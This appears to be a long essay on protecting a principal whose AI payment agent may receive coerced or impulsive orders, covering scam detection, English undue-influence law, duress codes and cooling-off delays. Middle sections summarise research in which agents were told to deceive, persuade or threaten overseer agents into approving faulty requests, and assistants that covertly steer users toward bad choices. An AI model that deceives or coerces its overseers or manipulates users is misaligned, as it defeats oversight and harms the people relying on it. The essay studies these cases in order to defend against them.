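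Bank staff can see a customer's face and whoever came in with her. A British scheme called the Banking Protocol trains them to spot warning signs. Staff used it to stop £54.7 million of fraudulent branch transfers in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. Customers lost £459.7 million to authorised fraud that year. These figures don't give a catch rate, because many victims pay online and never meet staff. They also don't separate what staff noticed about the customer from what they noticed about the transfer.

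The time available to notice a scam before the victim pays varies widely. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims paid within an hour, while 18% took at least two weeks. In the slower cases, the warning signs can come well before the payment. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, has identified victims of investment scams who first drained their savings, sold investments or took on debt. An agent that manages all the principal's accounts could notice that she sold her shares on Monday and borrowed money on Thursday, even if each bank saw only one of the two.

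A system that learns from reported scams will have gaps, however. PYMNTS found that 11% of victims told nobody, rising to 40% for romance scams. An emptied account is also a poor sign of scams in general, because most losses are small. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), which questioned 506 people who said they had recently been victims, 60% had lost less than £200 and only 5% more than £10,000. An emptied account is more useful to an agent looking only for large losses.

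### Why warnings fail

Only 33% of British adults read fraud warnings before paying, according to a survey reported by The Paypers and commissioned by Tunic Pay, which sells fraud prevention. Even reading the warning may not be enough. The British consumer organisation Which? says scammers get victims to pay mainly by creating overwhelming urgency and coaching them past their bank's warnings.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment that tested several remedies. The 8,958 British adults who completed it each handled three payments in a mock banking app: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and a tax demand. One was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and refuse the fraudulent one.

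With an ordinary app, 22% of participants paid the fraudster. Warnings that stressed how much people could lose reduced that share by about a fifth, but the benefit disappeared when the fraud came third, after participants had already seen the warnings twice. These warnings also had no effect on the fake tax demand, perhaps because people feared legal trouble more than losing money. In the most effective version, 4% of users paid the fraudster. It showed warnings only on risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone.

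That version also reduced the share of genuine payments people completed from 57% to 50%. Among people who would otherwise have paid, the new design therefore stopped about 82% of frauds and 12% of genuine payments. If the same rates held for the flagged British payments discussed earlier, of which about one in 128 is fraudulent, the app would stop about 19 genuine payments for every fraud. Some of those 19 payments would only be postponed. Akesson and colleagues think they may have overstated the effect on genuine payments, because they told participants beforehand that some requests might be fraudulent. But they probably overstated the effect on fraud too, since nobody in the experiment had a scammer on the phone telling them which button to press.

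A scammer may coach the principal to say that a payment is for "a new kitchen", which makes it less useful to ask her what it is for. As with a claimed emergency, the agent should look for older evidence, such as a builder's quote in her email.

Results from real customers are encouraging but harder to interpret. National Australia Bank says that over six months its customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after real-time alerts, about four times what the bank itself stopped or recovered. The figure comes from *Scam prevention*, a blog post by BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, and may include many genuine payments. Australia's consumer regulator also sent letters to potential scam victims, and their risky transfers fell by 75%, according to The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*. Some recipients would have stopped anyway. One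 advantage of a letter over a pop-up is that the victim may read it when the scammer is not on the line.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can read a conversation for signs of pressure that fixed rules would miss. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested how well models do this. The researchers had some models play users facing decisions, such as whether to make a risky investment or report misconduct at work. Other models played assistants that either helped the user or secretly steered them towards a bad choice. The researchers then asked models to identify the manipulators.

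When the detectors had to answer yes or no, they flagged almost no honest assistants but missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When they scored each conversation from 0 to 10 and the researchers used a threshold of 2, the detectors missed 20%. The detectors did best on financial decisions, where false claims and pressure tactics may be easier to see. Assistants that planned their manipulation in advance received lower scores and persuaded more users.

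These rates are a poor guide to what a current model would catch, because the users were simulated and the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well out of date. The improvement from 73% to 20% is more useful because it came from changing the question, not the model. A designer should therefore ask the model for a score and choose the threshold by measuring false alarms.

These detectors had access to what the manipulator said, which a payment agent often lacks. When someone posing as a banker phones the principal, the agent receives only the principal's instruction.

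### Pressure between agents

An instruction can also come through a second agent, such as one that approves invoices for the principal's business. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such an agent can be talked into approving something it should refuse. In three settings, an overseer agent judged a request against a written policy. Every request had a fault that justified refusal, such as a known type of security weakness in code. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer, and each side could send up to four messages. For coercion, they gave the requesting agent tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or raise the risk of harm to a named person.

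Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 19 and instructions to coerce by 6. The coercion figure is low partly because some models refused to make threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. All three figures include the effect of persistence, because an attacker could keep arguing after the overseer refused, whereas the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

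The overseers recognised open threats well. When they refused a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it did not affect their decision. When they approved such a request, they never gave the threat as a reason. They were much worse at resisting false or uncheckable claims. In the code reviews, some attackers asserted things they had no way of knowing about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it, and the overseers repeated these claims as fact.

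Agents that negotiate for different people are also vulnerable to lies and threats. In another setting, two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The attacking agent got its preferred time in 3% of runs when it negotiated fairly, 70% when it lied and 54% when it made threats. Another 45% of the runs with threats ended with no meeting.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed system would not give an agent such power to punish its overseer. But an agent needs no special power to lie to its overseer, and an approval based on a lie looks ordinary to the next agent. The payment agent should therefore treat the approval as a report and check the facts behind it itself, such as the supplier's bank details. It should also receive the history of the request, because an approval that follows three refusals deserves more suspicion than one given immediately.

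### The Etridge rule

English judges have faced a similar problem with pressure inside families, which a bank can rarely see. The leading authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a judgment by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It covered eight cases in which a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business. Each wife later said her husband had used undue influence, meaning he had abused his power or her trust to get her agreement.

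The court held that a bank must take protective steps whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if she seems happy and the bank knows nothing about the marriage. It did not ask banks to detect undue influence. The rule is justified because the deal on its face exposes her to risk with no financial benefit, and because deals of this kind carry a substantial risk that the husband has wronged her. The rule also protects husbands, unmarried partners and anyone else who guarantees a debt for non-commercial reasons.

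The bank then has to do four things:

1. Write to the wife directly, explain why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and ask her to choose one.
2. Send the solicitor the details of the husband's debts and the proposed loan, with his consent. If he refuses, the loan cannot go ahead.
3. Tell the solicitor if it suspects that the husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely.
4. Wait for the solicitor's written confirmation that she has received the advice.

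The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband. The solicitor explains that she could lose her home, tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to proceed.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, rejected a duty for solicitors to establish that the wife was acting freely. He thought that many wives would be outraged by the questions, that solicitors were not equipped to find the answer, and that the inquiry would cost too much when only a minority of husbands had done anything wrong. The solicitor may advise against the deal but cannot veto it just because it is unwise, and should refuse to act only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

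Lord Bingham expected these steps to practically eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Advice gives a deceived person the missing information, but it helps a frightened person less because she may already have fully understood the deal.

The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) extended the rule to loans that are only partly for one partner's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged a house, and the bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had used undue influence, but the lower courts held that the bank had no duty to act because his debts made up only about a tenth of a largely joint loan. The Supreme Court held that the protective steps are required whenever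 more than a trivial part of a loan is for one partner's benefit. This simple test lets staff follow a routine without judging each couple, although they must still look into specific "red flags".

### What an agent could copy

An agent could use the same kind of trigger, taking protective steps whenever the principal asked to take on somebody else's debt or make a large gift of money to someone close to her, regardless of how she sounded. Because every such order would get the same treatment, the check would not imply that anyone was under suspicion, and a controlling husband could not infer from it that his wife had complained.

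The rule needs a lower limit. Lord Nicholls observed that the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every Christmas present. When courts decide whether a gift needs explaining, they ask whether it is too large to be explained by ordinary motives such as friendship or charity. The principal could tell her agent in advance what amount to use as the limit.

Privacy is harder for an agent to provide than for a solicitor, who can meet the wife alone. In an earlier case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the House of Lords had wanted the bank to do this. According to The Independent, it considered a personal interview essential because people often did not read written warnings and husbands sometimes intercepted them. An agent's message can also go unread or be intercepted, and even on a device that the principal chose for this purpose, the agent cannot be sure that nobody is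 reading over her shoulder.

The agent may also be a poor independent adviser. If the husband set it up or can read its records, the principal needs advice from someone else. The House of Lords let the same solicitor act for both spouses unless their interests conflicted, mainly because a second solicitor would cost more. That reason makes sense for a home loan, but it is weaker when a separate adviser could explain a transfer in a ten-minute call.

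Banks want the solicitor's letter partly because it makes the guarantee much harder for the wife to challenge later. Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* told the court that the advice was often so perfunctory that the system was "a charade". A company that provides agents could come to use a quick private confirmation in the same way, to shift losses onto the principal. The designer should judge the check by whether it changes what people do, not by how many people complete it.

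### Wrong flags and lost privacy

Some signs that look suspicious are lasting features of a person's life, so the same people can face false holds repeatedly. A payment to a new builder looks unusual once, but a nurse on permanent nights gives orders at 4 a.m. every week, a man with Parkinson's disease may always type unevenly, and a woman writing in her third language may always sound abrupt.

Suppose a detector wrongly holds 1% of genuine orders overall, but 10% of those from a group that gives 5% of all orders. That group then suffers half of the false holds. The overall rate doesn't show this, so the designer has to measure false holds for each group, with the help of people who volunteer to say which group they belong to.

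Comparing each principal with her own habits removes some of these errors. But habits also change for innocent reasons, such as a broken wrist or a new baby, and a real emergency may leave her frightened, hurried and awake at an unusual hour.

Extra caution can also affect some groups more than others. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, participants aged 65 or over were 3 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to pay the fraudster, but 23 points less likely to complete genuine payments. The researchers suggest that older people may be quicker to abandon a payment at the first sign of fraud because they are less familiar with the technology. A further alert might therefore stop more of their genuine payments than fraudulent ones.

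Watching for distress also intrudes on privacy. An agent needs the payee and the amount to make any payment, but to recognise unusual behaviour it also has to learn what is usual, which means storing information about how the principal speaks, types and sleeps. Public support is modest even for letting banks share transaction or account data with each other to prevent fraud, which is much less intrusive than monitoring moods. In the Payment Systems Regulator's survey, 58% of British adults agreed that banks should do this, and only 34% said they understood how banks share such data now.

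A violent partner could use a record of the principal's distress against her, as could a fraudster who wanted to know when she was easiest to rush. An agent should look for distress only if the principal herself has turned the feature on. The analysis should run on her own device, and the agent should delete the measurements once it has decided what to do. Except with impulsive commands, distress should only strengthen a check that the transaction already justifies.

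### How adversaries avoid known signs

Any sign becomes less reliable once people know about it. *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, which the House of Lords decided alongside *O'Brien*, shows how easy a sign can be to hide. A husband pressed his wife into remortgaging their home so that he could buy shares, but the lender believed the money was for a second home. The loan therefore looked like an ordinary joint loan, which does not trigger the protective steps. The wife proved undue influence, but the lender had not known of it and could still enforce the mortgage. Similarly, the bank in the Waller-Edwards case did not know that £142,000 of the loan would go to the partner's former wife.

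A designer can give more weight to signs that are hard for a scammer to avoid. He can easily tell his victim to stay calm and wait until office hours, but splitting £40,000 into small payments takes him longer. Avoiding a new payee is harder still, because he would have to take over an account that she already pays.

An agent may also be able to check the stated purpose after the money moves. In a case like *Pitt*, it could send the loan only to the solicitor handling the purchase of the second home. A husband who wanted the money for shares would then also have to fake a house, a seller and a solicitor.

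## Giving the principal a duress code

A principal with a robber beside her cannot openly tell her agent what is happening, but she can signal it with a duress code agreed on beforehand. For example, she might have two PINs for approving large payments, both of which appear to work. Entering the second, the duress code, also signals to the payment system that she is acting under threat, so the system can limit the payment, raise a silent alarm or do both. The agent then doesn't have to infer a threat from her typing or voice. A duress code doesn't help a principal who trusts someone posing as her banker, because she doesn't know that she is in danger.

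Robbers can read about duress codes too, so a code has to work against someone who expects it.

### What a coercer can do

Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), make four assumptions about the person issuing the threats:

1. He knows how the system works, though not the victim's codes. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a design should stay secure even when everyone knows it.
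2. He can watch what she types, or make her reveal a code and type it himself.
3. He can make her log in several times, with a different code each time, unless the system prevents it.
4. He can make her write down her codes and then choose among them at random.

Under the fourth assumption, she doesn't choose which code is used. If she did, she would type the duress code, so a careful robber has her write down both codes and tosses a coin to pick one.

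The right defence also depends on how long the coercer can stay and what he wants. A robber at a cash machine must leave soon, while an employer or a partner can keep up the pressure for months. Some coercers can't risk even one alarm, but others don't care about an alarm as long as they eventually get the real code.

Clark and Hengartner use the name 2P for the familiar scheme with one real password and one duress password. In their example, an intruder forces an employee to switch off an office alarm. Either code switches it off, but the duress code also summons the police, who arrive before the intruder can get away. Making her enter both codes would guarantee that the police come, so his best attack is to pick one at random, which works half the time. With one real code and *k* duress codes, he picks the real one with probability 1/(*k* + 1), so nine duress codes would cut his chance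 to one in ten.

Those odds assume he gets only one pick. A robber who expects to be gone before the police arrive can make the principal approve the £40,000 payment again with another code. After *m* different codes, the chance that one of them was real is *m*/(*k* + 1). With nine duress codes, that is 30% after three tries and 100% after ten, while with 2P it reaches 100% after two.

Clark and Hengartner's remedy, 2P-lock, locks the account whenever someone enters two different valid codes within a set period, and keeps it locked for longer than the robber can stay. The order of the codes must not matter, because if the duress code alone caused the lock, he could threaten to hurt the principal if the account locked, and she would have to enter the real one. 2P-lock again leaves him with a single random pick, unless he knows that she used her real code, say, an hour ago. He can then infer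 from a lock that the code she has just entered is the false one. A principal who approved every small errand with her code would nearly always be exposed in this way, so an agent should ask for the code only for high-stakes instructions.

A persistent coercer can wait for the lock to expire, or trigger it repeatedly to shut the principal out of her own account. He can also work through any fixed set of duress codes. Clark and Hengartner's P-Compliment scheme therefore treats every password except the real one as a duress code. She can never run out of codes, but every typing mistake sends a distress signal, and she won't notice because the system has to look normal.

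5-Dictionary reduces this problem. The real password is a set of five dictionary words, any other five dictionary words are a duress code, and anything else produces an error message. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 2⁷³ combinations, too many for anyone to guess the real one. Most typing mistakes should produce something that isn't a word, though Clark and Hengartner say that this needs checking against data on real mistakes. Typing "form" for "from" would still raise an alarm. Because the supply of duress codes is almost unlimited, a coercer who demands a list of twenty phrases may get twenty false ones, so picking one at random doesn't help him find the real password.

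| Scheme | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2P | One real code and one duress code | The robber makes her use both |
| 2P-lock | Using both within a set period locks the account | A persistent coercer waits, or locks her out deliberately |
| P-Compliment | Every password but the real one is a duress code | Any typing mistake is a false alarm |
| 5-Dictionary | Any other five dictionary words are a duress code | The phrase is long, and some typing mistakes are words |

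A good duress code also prevents the victim from proving that she has *not* used it. This is useful in an election, because someone who buys a vote can't be sure of getting what he paid for, but it could be dangerous in a robbery. A principal who has given up her real code can't convince the robber that it is real, and he may keep threatening her.

### Lessons from online voting

Some of the best evidence on whether ordinary people can use duress codes comes from research on voting from home, where no polling booth shields a voter from a bullying husband. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the first formal treatment of the problem was a scheme called JCJ, in which voters can create fake credentials that look exactly like the real one. The system accepts a vote cast with a fake credential but silently leaves it out of the count.

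*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock election in which 150 people, recruited in a suburban park in Boston, registered and voted. The researchers introduced 120 of them to fake credentials. Of these, 96% understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would create one in real life. Among the 92 who created one in the study, nine (10%) failed to vote with their real credential when told to. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked theirs distinctively, and the researchers could not establish what went wrong.

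The participants voted within minutes of registering, and nobody was threatening them. A principal who set up her code two years ago and is now being threatened with a knife would probably do worse. Merino and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Neto's group, in which all participants succeeded with a credential they received on a memory stick or by email, but only 85% succeeded when they had to set their own password.

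Some designers have tried to spare voters from keeping a secret. In Loki, a scheme published in 2024, a person can vote repeatedly and marks a ballot as free by listing which of her earlier ballots were free. Under threat, she gives a false list. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) showed in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* that a coercer can often guess the true list because voting habits are predictable. Using data from Estonian elections, they calculated that a single forged ballot could succeed about 20% of the time and a coercer with time for a few more would succeed more than 80% of the time.

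They then proved that no voting scheme in a large class, which includes all the well-known ones, can protect a voter from coercion that lasts until the polls close unless she and the authorities share a secret beforehand. Without that secret, roughly, a coercer who takes her keys and reads the public record can produce any signal that she can. The proof covers only voting, but it should worry anyone who hopes that an agent will recognise duress just by knowing its principal well, because a partner who has read the same messages can imitate whatever the agent has learned to expect.

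Voting also has an advantage over payments, because a ballot is counted among many others and the coercer rarely learns what became of it. As an exception, Qiao and colleagues mention a coercer who makes the voter choose a candidate nobody else supports. If the published result shows no votes for that candidate, he knows that she tricked him. A coercer who demands a payment to his own account can always detect the trick by checking his balance.

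### Emergency PINs for cash machines

The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), requested by the US Congress, found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, despite a long-standing rumour that typing a PIN backwards calls the police. Joseph Zingher had patented a reverse-PIN system in 1998 and offered banks in Kansas a free trial, which they declined. His system needed special rules for PINs that are the same backwards, such as 2222 and 4334.

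The banks worried mainly that a frightened customer would fumble and the robber would think she was stalling. The Federal Trade Commission's staff found no evidence for or against this, because nobody had used the system. In *When your security is too secure*, Gutmann (2025) quotes with approval the cryptographer Jon Callas, who similarly objects that people under real duress are especially likely to make mistakes with a code they have never practised.

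Help may also come too late. In 2006, American police reached about 26% of reported robberies within five minutes, and another 39% within six to ten. Robbers could also adapt by waiting until the customer had withdrawn her money, as many apparently did already.

False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. The surveys that the staff cited put cash-machine crime at between one per million and one per 3.5 million transactions. If customers entered the emergency PIN by accident once in 10,000 transactions, there would be 100 to 350 false alarms for every crime. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo tested emergency buttons, not PINs, on several machines in Oakland. The police asked the bank to remove them within six months, after 500 alarms, all of them false. A code should cause fewer false alarms than a button that any passer-by can press, but owners of home burglar alarms also confuse their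 duress codes with their normal ones.

The staff concluded that the benefits might not exceed the costs, but stressed that their evidence was anecdotal. The case for giving an agent a duress code is somewhat stronger. Illinois officials saw little point in resisting a robber at a machine that paid out about $200 at most, but an agent may control a principal's life savings. One company can also add a code to its own agent, whereas a national emergency PIN would have required thousands of banks to cooperate.

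*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people, who favoured duress passwords for critical public systems and institutions, where a successful attack could do great harm, and for personal accounts such as banking. This suggests that people want duress codes, but it doesn't show that they would remember their code when they needed it.

### The missing security checks

Even a correctly used code fails if the receiver ignores it. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that ran sabotage in occupied Europe, and forced him to transmit to London. Time's *Books*, a review of the memoir by the German officer in charge, describes Lauwers's security check. He was supposed to garble every sixteenth letter, so a message without those errors meant the enemy had caught him.

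Lauwers left the errors out. Three days later London ordered him to prepare for an important drop, and by the end of the month an agent had parachuted into German hands. The deception lasted about twenty months, and SOE lost 54 agents, most of whom the Germans executed. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, grew suspicious because the messages from the Netherlands contained none of the coding mistakes that hunted operators make. He reported this in January 1943, but months passed before anyone acted.

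London sometimes made matters worse by asking about the check. Bross (1967), in *SOE in France*, recounts a similar case in France, in which headquarters replied to a captured operator, "Why have you forgotten security check? Hereafter please include." He then included it, which pleased his captors. The Independent reports that London also reminded one of the operators in the Netherlands to use his checks, which revealed to the Germans that they existed.

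A helpful AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If the principal normally ends large orders with an agreed phrase and leaves it out under threat, the obvious friendly response is "You forgot your safe phrase". The agent must never mention the code in the conversation that carried the order. A fixed rule should decide what happens when the phrase is missing, so that the agent cannot explain the omission away as London did.

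If the principal signals danger by leaving out an agreed phrase, they have nothing extra to type when frightened, and a thief who doesn't know about the phrase will give the signal unknowingly. But people also forget phrases, and if the agent had to tolerate frequent lapses, a missing phrase would soon be little evidence of danger.

### Keeping the code from the agent

For most principals a pair of PINs with a lock is probably enough, because a robber has little time and two PINs are easier to remember than five words. Voting designers sometimes make a similar compromise. The scheme in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) offers only imperfect protection against coercion in exchange for a trustworthy count and a system voters can understand.

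The agent's language model should not know either PIN. A robber can order the agent to print everything it remembers about security, and an impostor might trick it into doing so, as one tricked Ash into deleting its files. The principal should enter her PIN on a separate screen that sends it directly to other software. If she used a phrase in the chat instead, it would stay in the history, where others could find it.

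*ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for strengthening password storage, outlines a duress password scheme. An isolated component holds a second, secret way of checking each user's password. If the user enters the duress password, the login proceeds normally, but the component raises a silent alarm. Nobody has yet evaluated this part of the design.

The model should not receive the result of the check either. If it were told that the principal was in danger, its tone might change, or it might offer sympathy. The robber could also ask it whether she had used a duress code, and it would then have to lie, betray her or refuse to answer. A refusal would be suspicious if the model normally answered such questions. If it never receives the result, it can truthfully say that it doesn't know.

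The process for resetting a forgotten code needs the same protection. Clark and Hengartner warn that a coercer who can't get a usable code out of his victim may force her to reset it. In serious cases, they see no alternative to creating and resetting codes in a place free of coercion, such as a bank branch. Merino and colleagues similarly had voters create their credentials alone in a booth, in theory without their phones. An agent company with no branches might pay a bank or a notary to provide such a room.

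### What the coercer should see

The safest response to a duress code is one that the real code would also produce. Suppose the agent pays up to £1,000 to a new payee immediately and holds the rest of any larger sum until the next day, whichever PIN the principal enters. A robber who coerces her gets £1,000 and sees the rest pending. He can't tell which PIN she used, because the only difference is that the duress PIN raises an alarm he can't see. However, a principal who is buying a house also has to wait, which is a drawback of any delay meant to make coercion pointless.

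When a coercer threatens two people at once, such as the holders of a joint account, one may signal duress while the other cooperates. *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* therefore requires that the coercer be unable to tell which of them signalled. If their PINs produced different messages on the screen, he could compare the messages and punish the one who had resisted.

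A decoy reply also shows the coercer something false, such as a small balance or a message that the full £40,000 has gone. Clark and Hengartner consider a server that returns invented credit card numbers after a duress password. The coercer can make the victim log in with several passwords and compare the replies. If two replies differ, at least one is false. If the server has a limited stock of decoys, one will eventually appear under two passwords, which exposes it as false because the real data appears under only one. Clark and Hengartner leave the general problem unsolved.

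Decoys are even easier to expose when money is involved, and the principal could get hurt if one fails. A partner who saw last month's statement will not believe a balance of £900, and a robber's accomplice can check within minutes whether the £40,000 has arrived.

Most people would see nothing wrong in deceiving the robber if a decoy would work, though Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The stronger objection is that the message could also deceive other people. A principal who enters the duress code by mistake would read that her deposit had gone through, and could lose the house. An honest seller might hand over a car after seeing the same message on her screen. If an agent is willing to report payments it has not made, none of its principals can fully trust its confirmations.

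An agent should therefore not claim to have done something it hasn't. It can still say "Your bank has the instruction, and payments to new payees may take until tomorrow", if that is true whichever PIN the principal enters. This keeps the alarm secret without a false statement, and the principal agreed to the secrecy when she set up the code. A decoy balance is easier to justify than a decoy payment because fewer people would rely on it, but the agent should use one only if the principal has asked for it, knowing that a well-informed partner may recognize it as fake.

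### False triggers and dangerous alarms

Suppose the principal is under threat when she gives one of every 10,000 high-stakes orders, and always remembers the duress code when she is. If she also enters it by accident once in every 1,000 orders she gives freely, a duress signal is genuine about 9% of the time. If she makes mistakes as often as the voters in Boston, it is genuine about 0.1% of the time.

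A 9% chance of a robbery easily justifies limiting a £40,000 payment. It is much less clear that it justifies sending armed police to her door at 2 a.m., since their arrival could frighten an innocent family or turn a robbery into a siege. The principal should decide beforehand whether her code only limits the payment, also alerts a trusted contact, or calls the police. She could have a separate code for each, but she would then have more to remember under threat and be more likely to pick the wrong one.

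She also needs a way to cancel a false alarm. If the agent told her on screen that she had entered the wrong PIN, or let her cancel the alarm by typing the right one, a robber would insist that she type the right one. Somebody therefore has to contact her privately later, and until then a payment she really intended stays limited. The designer can make false alarms rarer by giving her two PINs that look nothing alike and a private place to practise them.

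### A partner who reads every conversation

About a quarter of Merino and colleagues' participants had experienced some form of voter coercion or knew someone who had, and they most often named family members as the source. A violent partner is the hardest coercer to deceive. He may have watched the principal enter her real code many times, so he will notice a different one. If he reads her conversations with the agent, he can also compare the orders that went through with those that stalled and work out what she did differently.

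In *Duress Unlock*, Marques, Guerreiro and Carriço (2014) propose a defence against someone this close. The phone is designed to treat its owner as under duress by default, so it opens in a restricted mode that is meant to look normal. She gets full access only by adding a small hidden gesture to her usual unlock pattern. The researchers showed eight students the pattern with the gesture and asked them to copy it. Two added a full return stroke, which the phone accepted. Only one of the other six ever succeeded, once and by accident. After an explanation, the students succeeded in 90% of attempts on average.

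A test in which eight students copied a pattern for a few minutes is weak evidence of what a husband could notice over a year. Marques and colleagues also concede that the gesture would be useless once people knew about it, so their test version violates Kerckhoffs' principle. They suggest letting each owner choose from a large vocabulary of gestures.

Simply having a duress code can give her away. In *On Deniability and Duress*, Specter (2017) imagines a journalist at a border whose unusual security software makes the guards suspicious, and argues that such protection must be built into every device. An agent should likewise offer duress codes to all its principals as a standard feature, with nothing in the visible settings or payment history to show who has set one up. Even that may not protect her if her partner manages the account, because he may have set up her codes himself.

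A limited payment may protect the principal from a robber but expose her to a coercive partner, who will still be there when the money doesn't arrive. She may prefer a code that lets the payment through and sends a silent request for help, or no code. The voting system that Merino and colleagues tested has a variant for voters who cannot hide a real credential at home. The voter chooses a proxy to cast her real vote and leaves the booth with only fake credentials. A principal could similarly keep only duress codes at home and leave the real approval of large payments to someone her partner cannot reach.

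## Setting a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period is a fixed time before an instruction takes effect, or during which the principal can reverse it. For example, an agent might always hold most of a large payment to a new payee until the next day. This leaves a robber little to gain, even if his victim forgets her duress code, and gives a furious principal time to calm down. The agent doesn't need a detector or have to guess anyone's state of mind, but the wait slows every genuine order of the same kind.

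### Delaying an action or reversing it

A delay keeps the money, file or message where it is, while a right to reverse lets the principal act now and undo the action later. Reversal suits a principal in a hurry, because the seller of the house gets her deposit at once. But it works only if the recipient is both able and obliged to give back what was sent. A shop will probably still be there to give a refund in a fortnight, but a thief may empty his account within minutes, and nobody can take back a secret. The "undo send" button in many email programs is a delay despite its name, since the program waits some seconds before sending anything.

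A designer can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. An agent told to delete photographs could move them to a folder that empties itself after thirty days. But the agent has to tell the principal about the folder, because she may want the photographs gone before her husband searches the laptop.

A delay can give an impulse time to pass, and it can deny a coercer or scammer an immediate gain. To help an angry principal, the delay only has to outlast her anger, and it works even if nobody else knows about it. To deter a robber, it has to last longer than he can stay, he has to know about it before he threatens her, and she must be unable to shorten it. A right to reverse the instruction later protects her less well from a robber, because he can threaten to come back if she uses it.

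### Preference reversal

Psychologists have a simple model of how waiting could change a choice. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, give its most familiar form, which Mazur proposed in 1987:

value = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*A* is what a reward would be worth now, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose *D* is in days, *k* is 1, and someone can choose either £50 or £80 a day later.

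| | Value of £50 | Value of £80 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| The £50 is available now | 50/1 = 50 | 80/2 = 40 |
| Both come two days later | 50/3 = 16.7 | 80/4 = 20 |

She takes the £50 if she can have it now, but prefers the £80 if both are delayed by two days. The extra day's wait for the £80 doubles the denominator in the first case and raises it by only a third in the second. With these numbers, her preference switches when the £50 is 16 hours away. Someone who discounted at a constant rate would never switch. If every day of waiting halved a reward's value, the £50 would be worth more than the £80 both now (50 against 40) and with the two-day delay (12.5 against 10).

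Experimenters have seen such reversals in animals and people. In *Preference Reversal* (1981), every animal first chose a small, almost immediate reward over a larger one that came four seconds later, but switched to the larger one as the experimenters delayed both further. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* reports that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer.

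The formula implies that holding an order may not help if the agent asks for confirmation only when the wait ends. Suppose a gambler orders a £400 transfer to a betting site at 2 a.m., and the agent holds it for a day and then asks whether he still wants it. The formula predicts that he will say yes again, because the bet is once more moments away. He is more likely to refuse while the bet is still distant, so the agent should ask him at 10 a.m. about a payment that will leave at 6 p.m. If he says no, the agent should cancel the payment, and any new order should start a new wait.

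### Where the model misleads

With *k* at 1, £40,000 in a year's time would be worth about £109 today, so these numbers are unsuitable for a house purchase. The formula is also unreliable for small sums. Read and colleagues asked people to choose between a smaller, earlier gift certificate and a larger, later one, first several weeks ahead and then again just before the smaller one was due. The formula predicts that most of those who changed their minds would become more impatient, but just as many became more patient.

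Earlier studies of this kind had conflicting results. Among 23 patients in a substance abuse programme, those who changed their minds mostly became more impatient as the payment date approached, but among 38 business students most changes were towards patience. Read and colleagues suspect that the members of each group discussed the choice and moved towards the group's prevailing view.

Many other experiments ask people about near and distant rewards in a single sitting, where preferences can appear to reverse for ordinary reasons, without anyone changing their mind. Read and colleagues imagine a boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He sensibly prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because he wants to buy her a present. He also prefers $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six, because the birthday will have passed.

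A change of mind caused by new information can also look like impatience. According to Read and colleagues, the women in the childbirth study who changed their minds about anaesthesia were nearly all first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain. This conflicts with Loewenstein's account, in which experienced mothers also changed their minds. If Read and colleagues are right, the study is weaker evidence that a passing state distorts choice and stronger evidence that people learn from that state.

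Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) suggest in *Complexity and Time* that some people who look impatient may just find it difficult to value a future payment. They found almost the same pattern of choices in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and the pattern grew stronger when they made the calculations harder. An agent could help such people more by doing the calculation than by making them wait.

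The formula also leaves out anger. A principal who empties her account to spite her brother is not choosing an early reward over a later one. Her wish may fade because her anger fades, the process Loewenstein describes, but the formula cannot be used to predict how long that takes.

### Time to think

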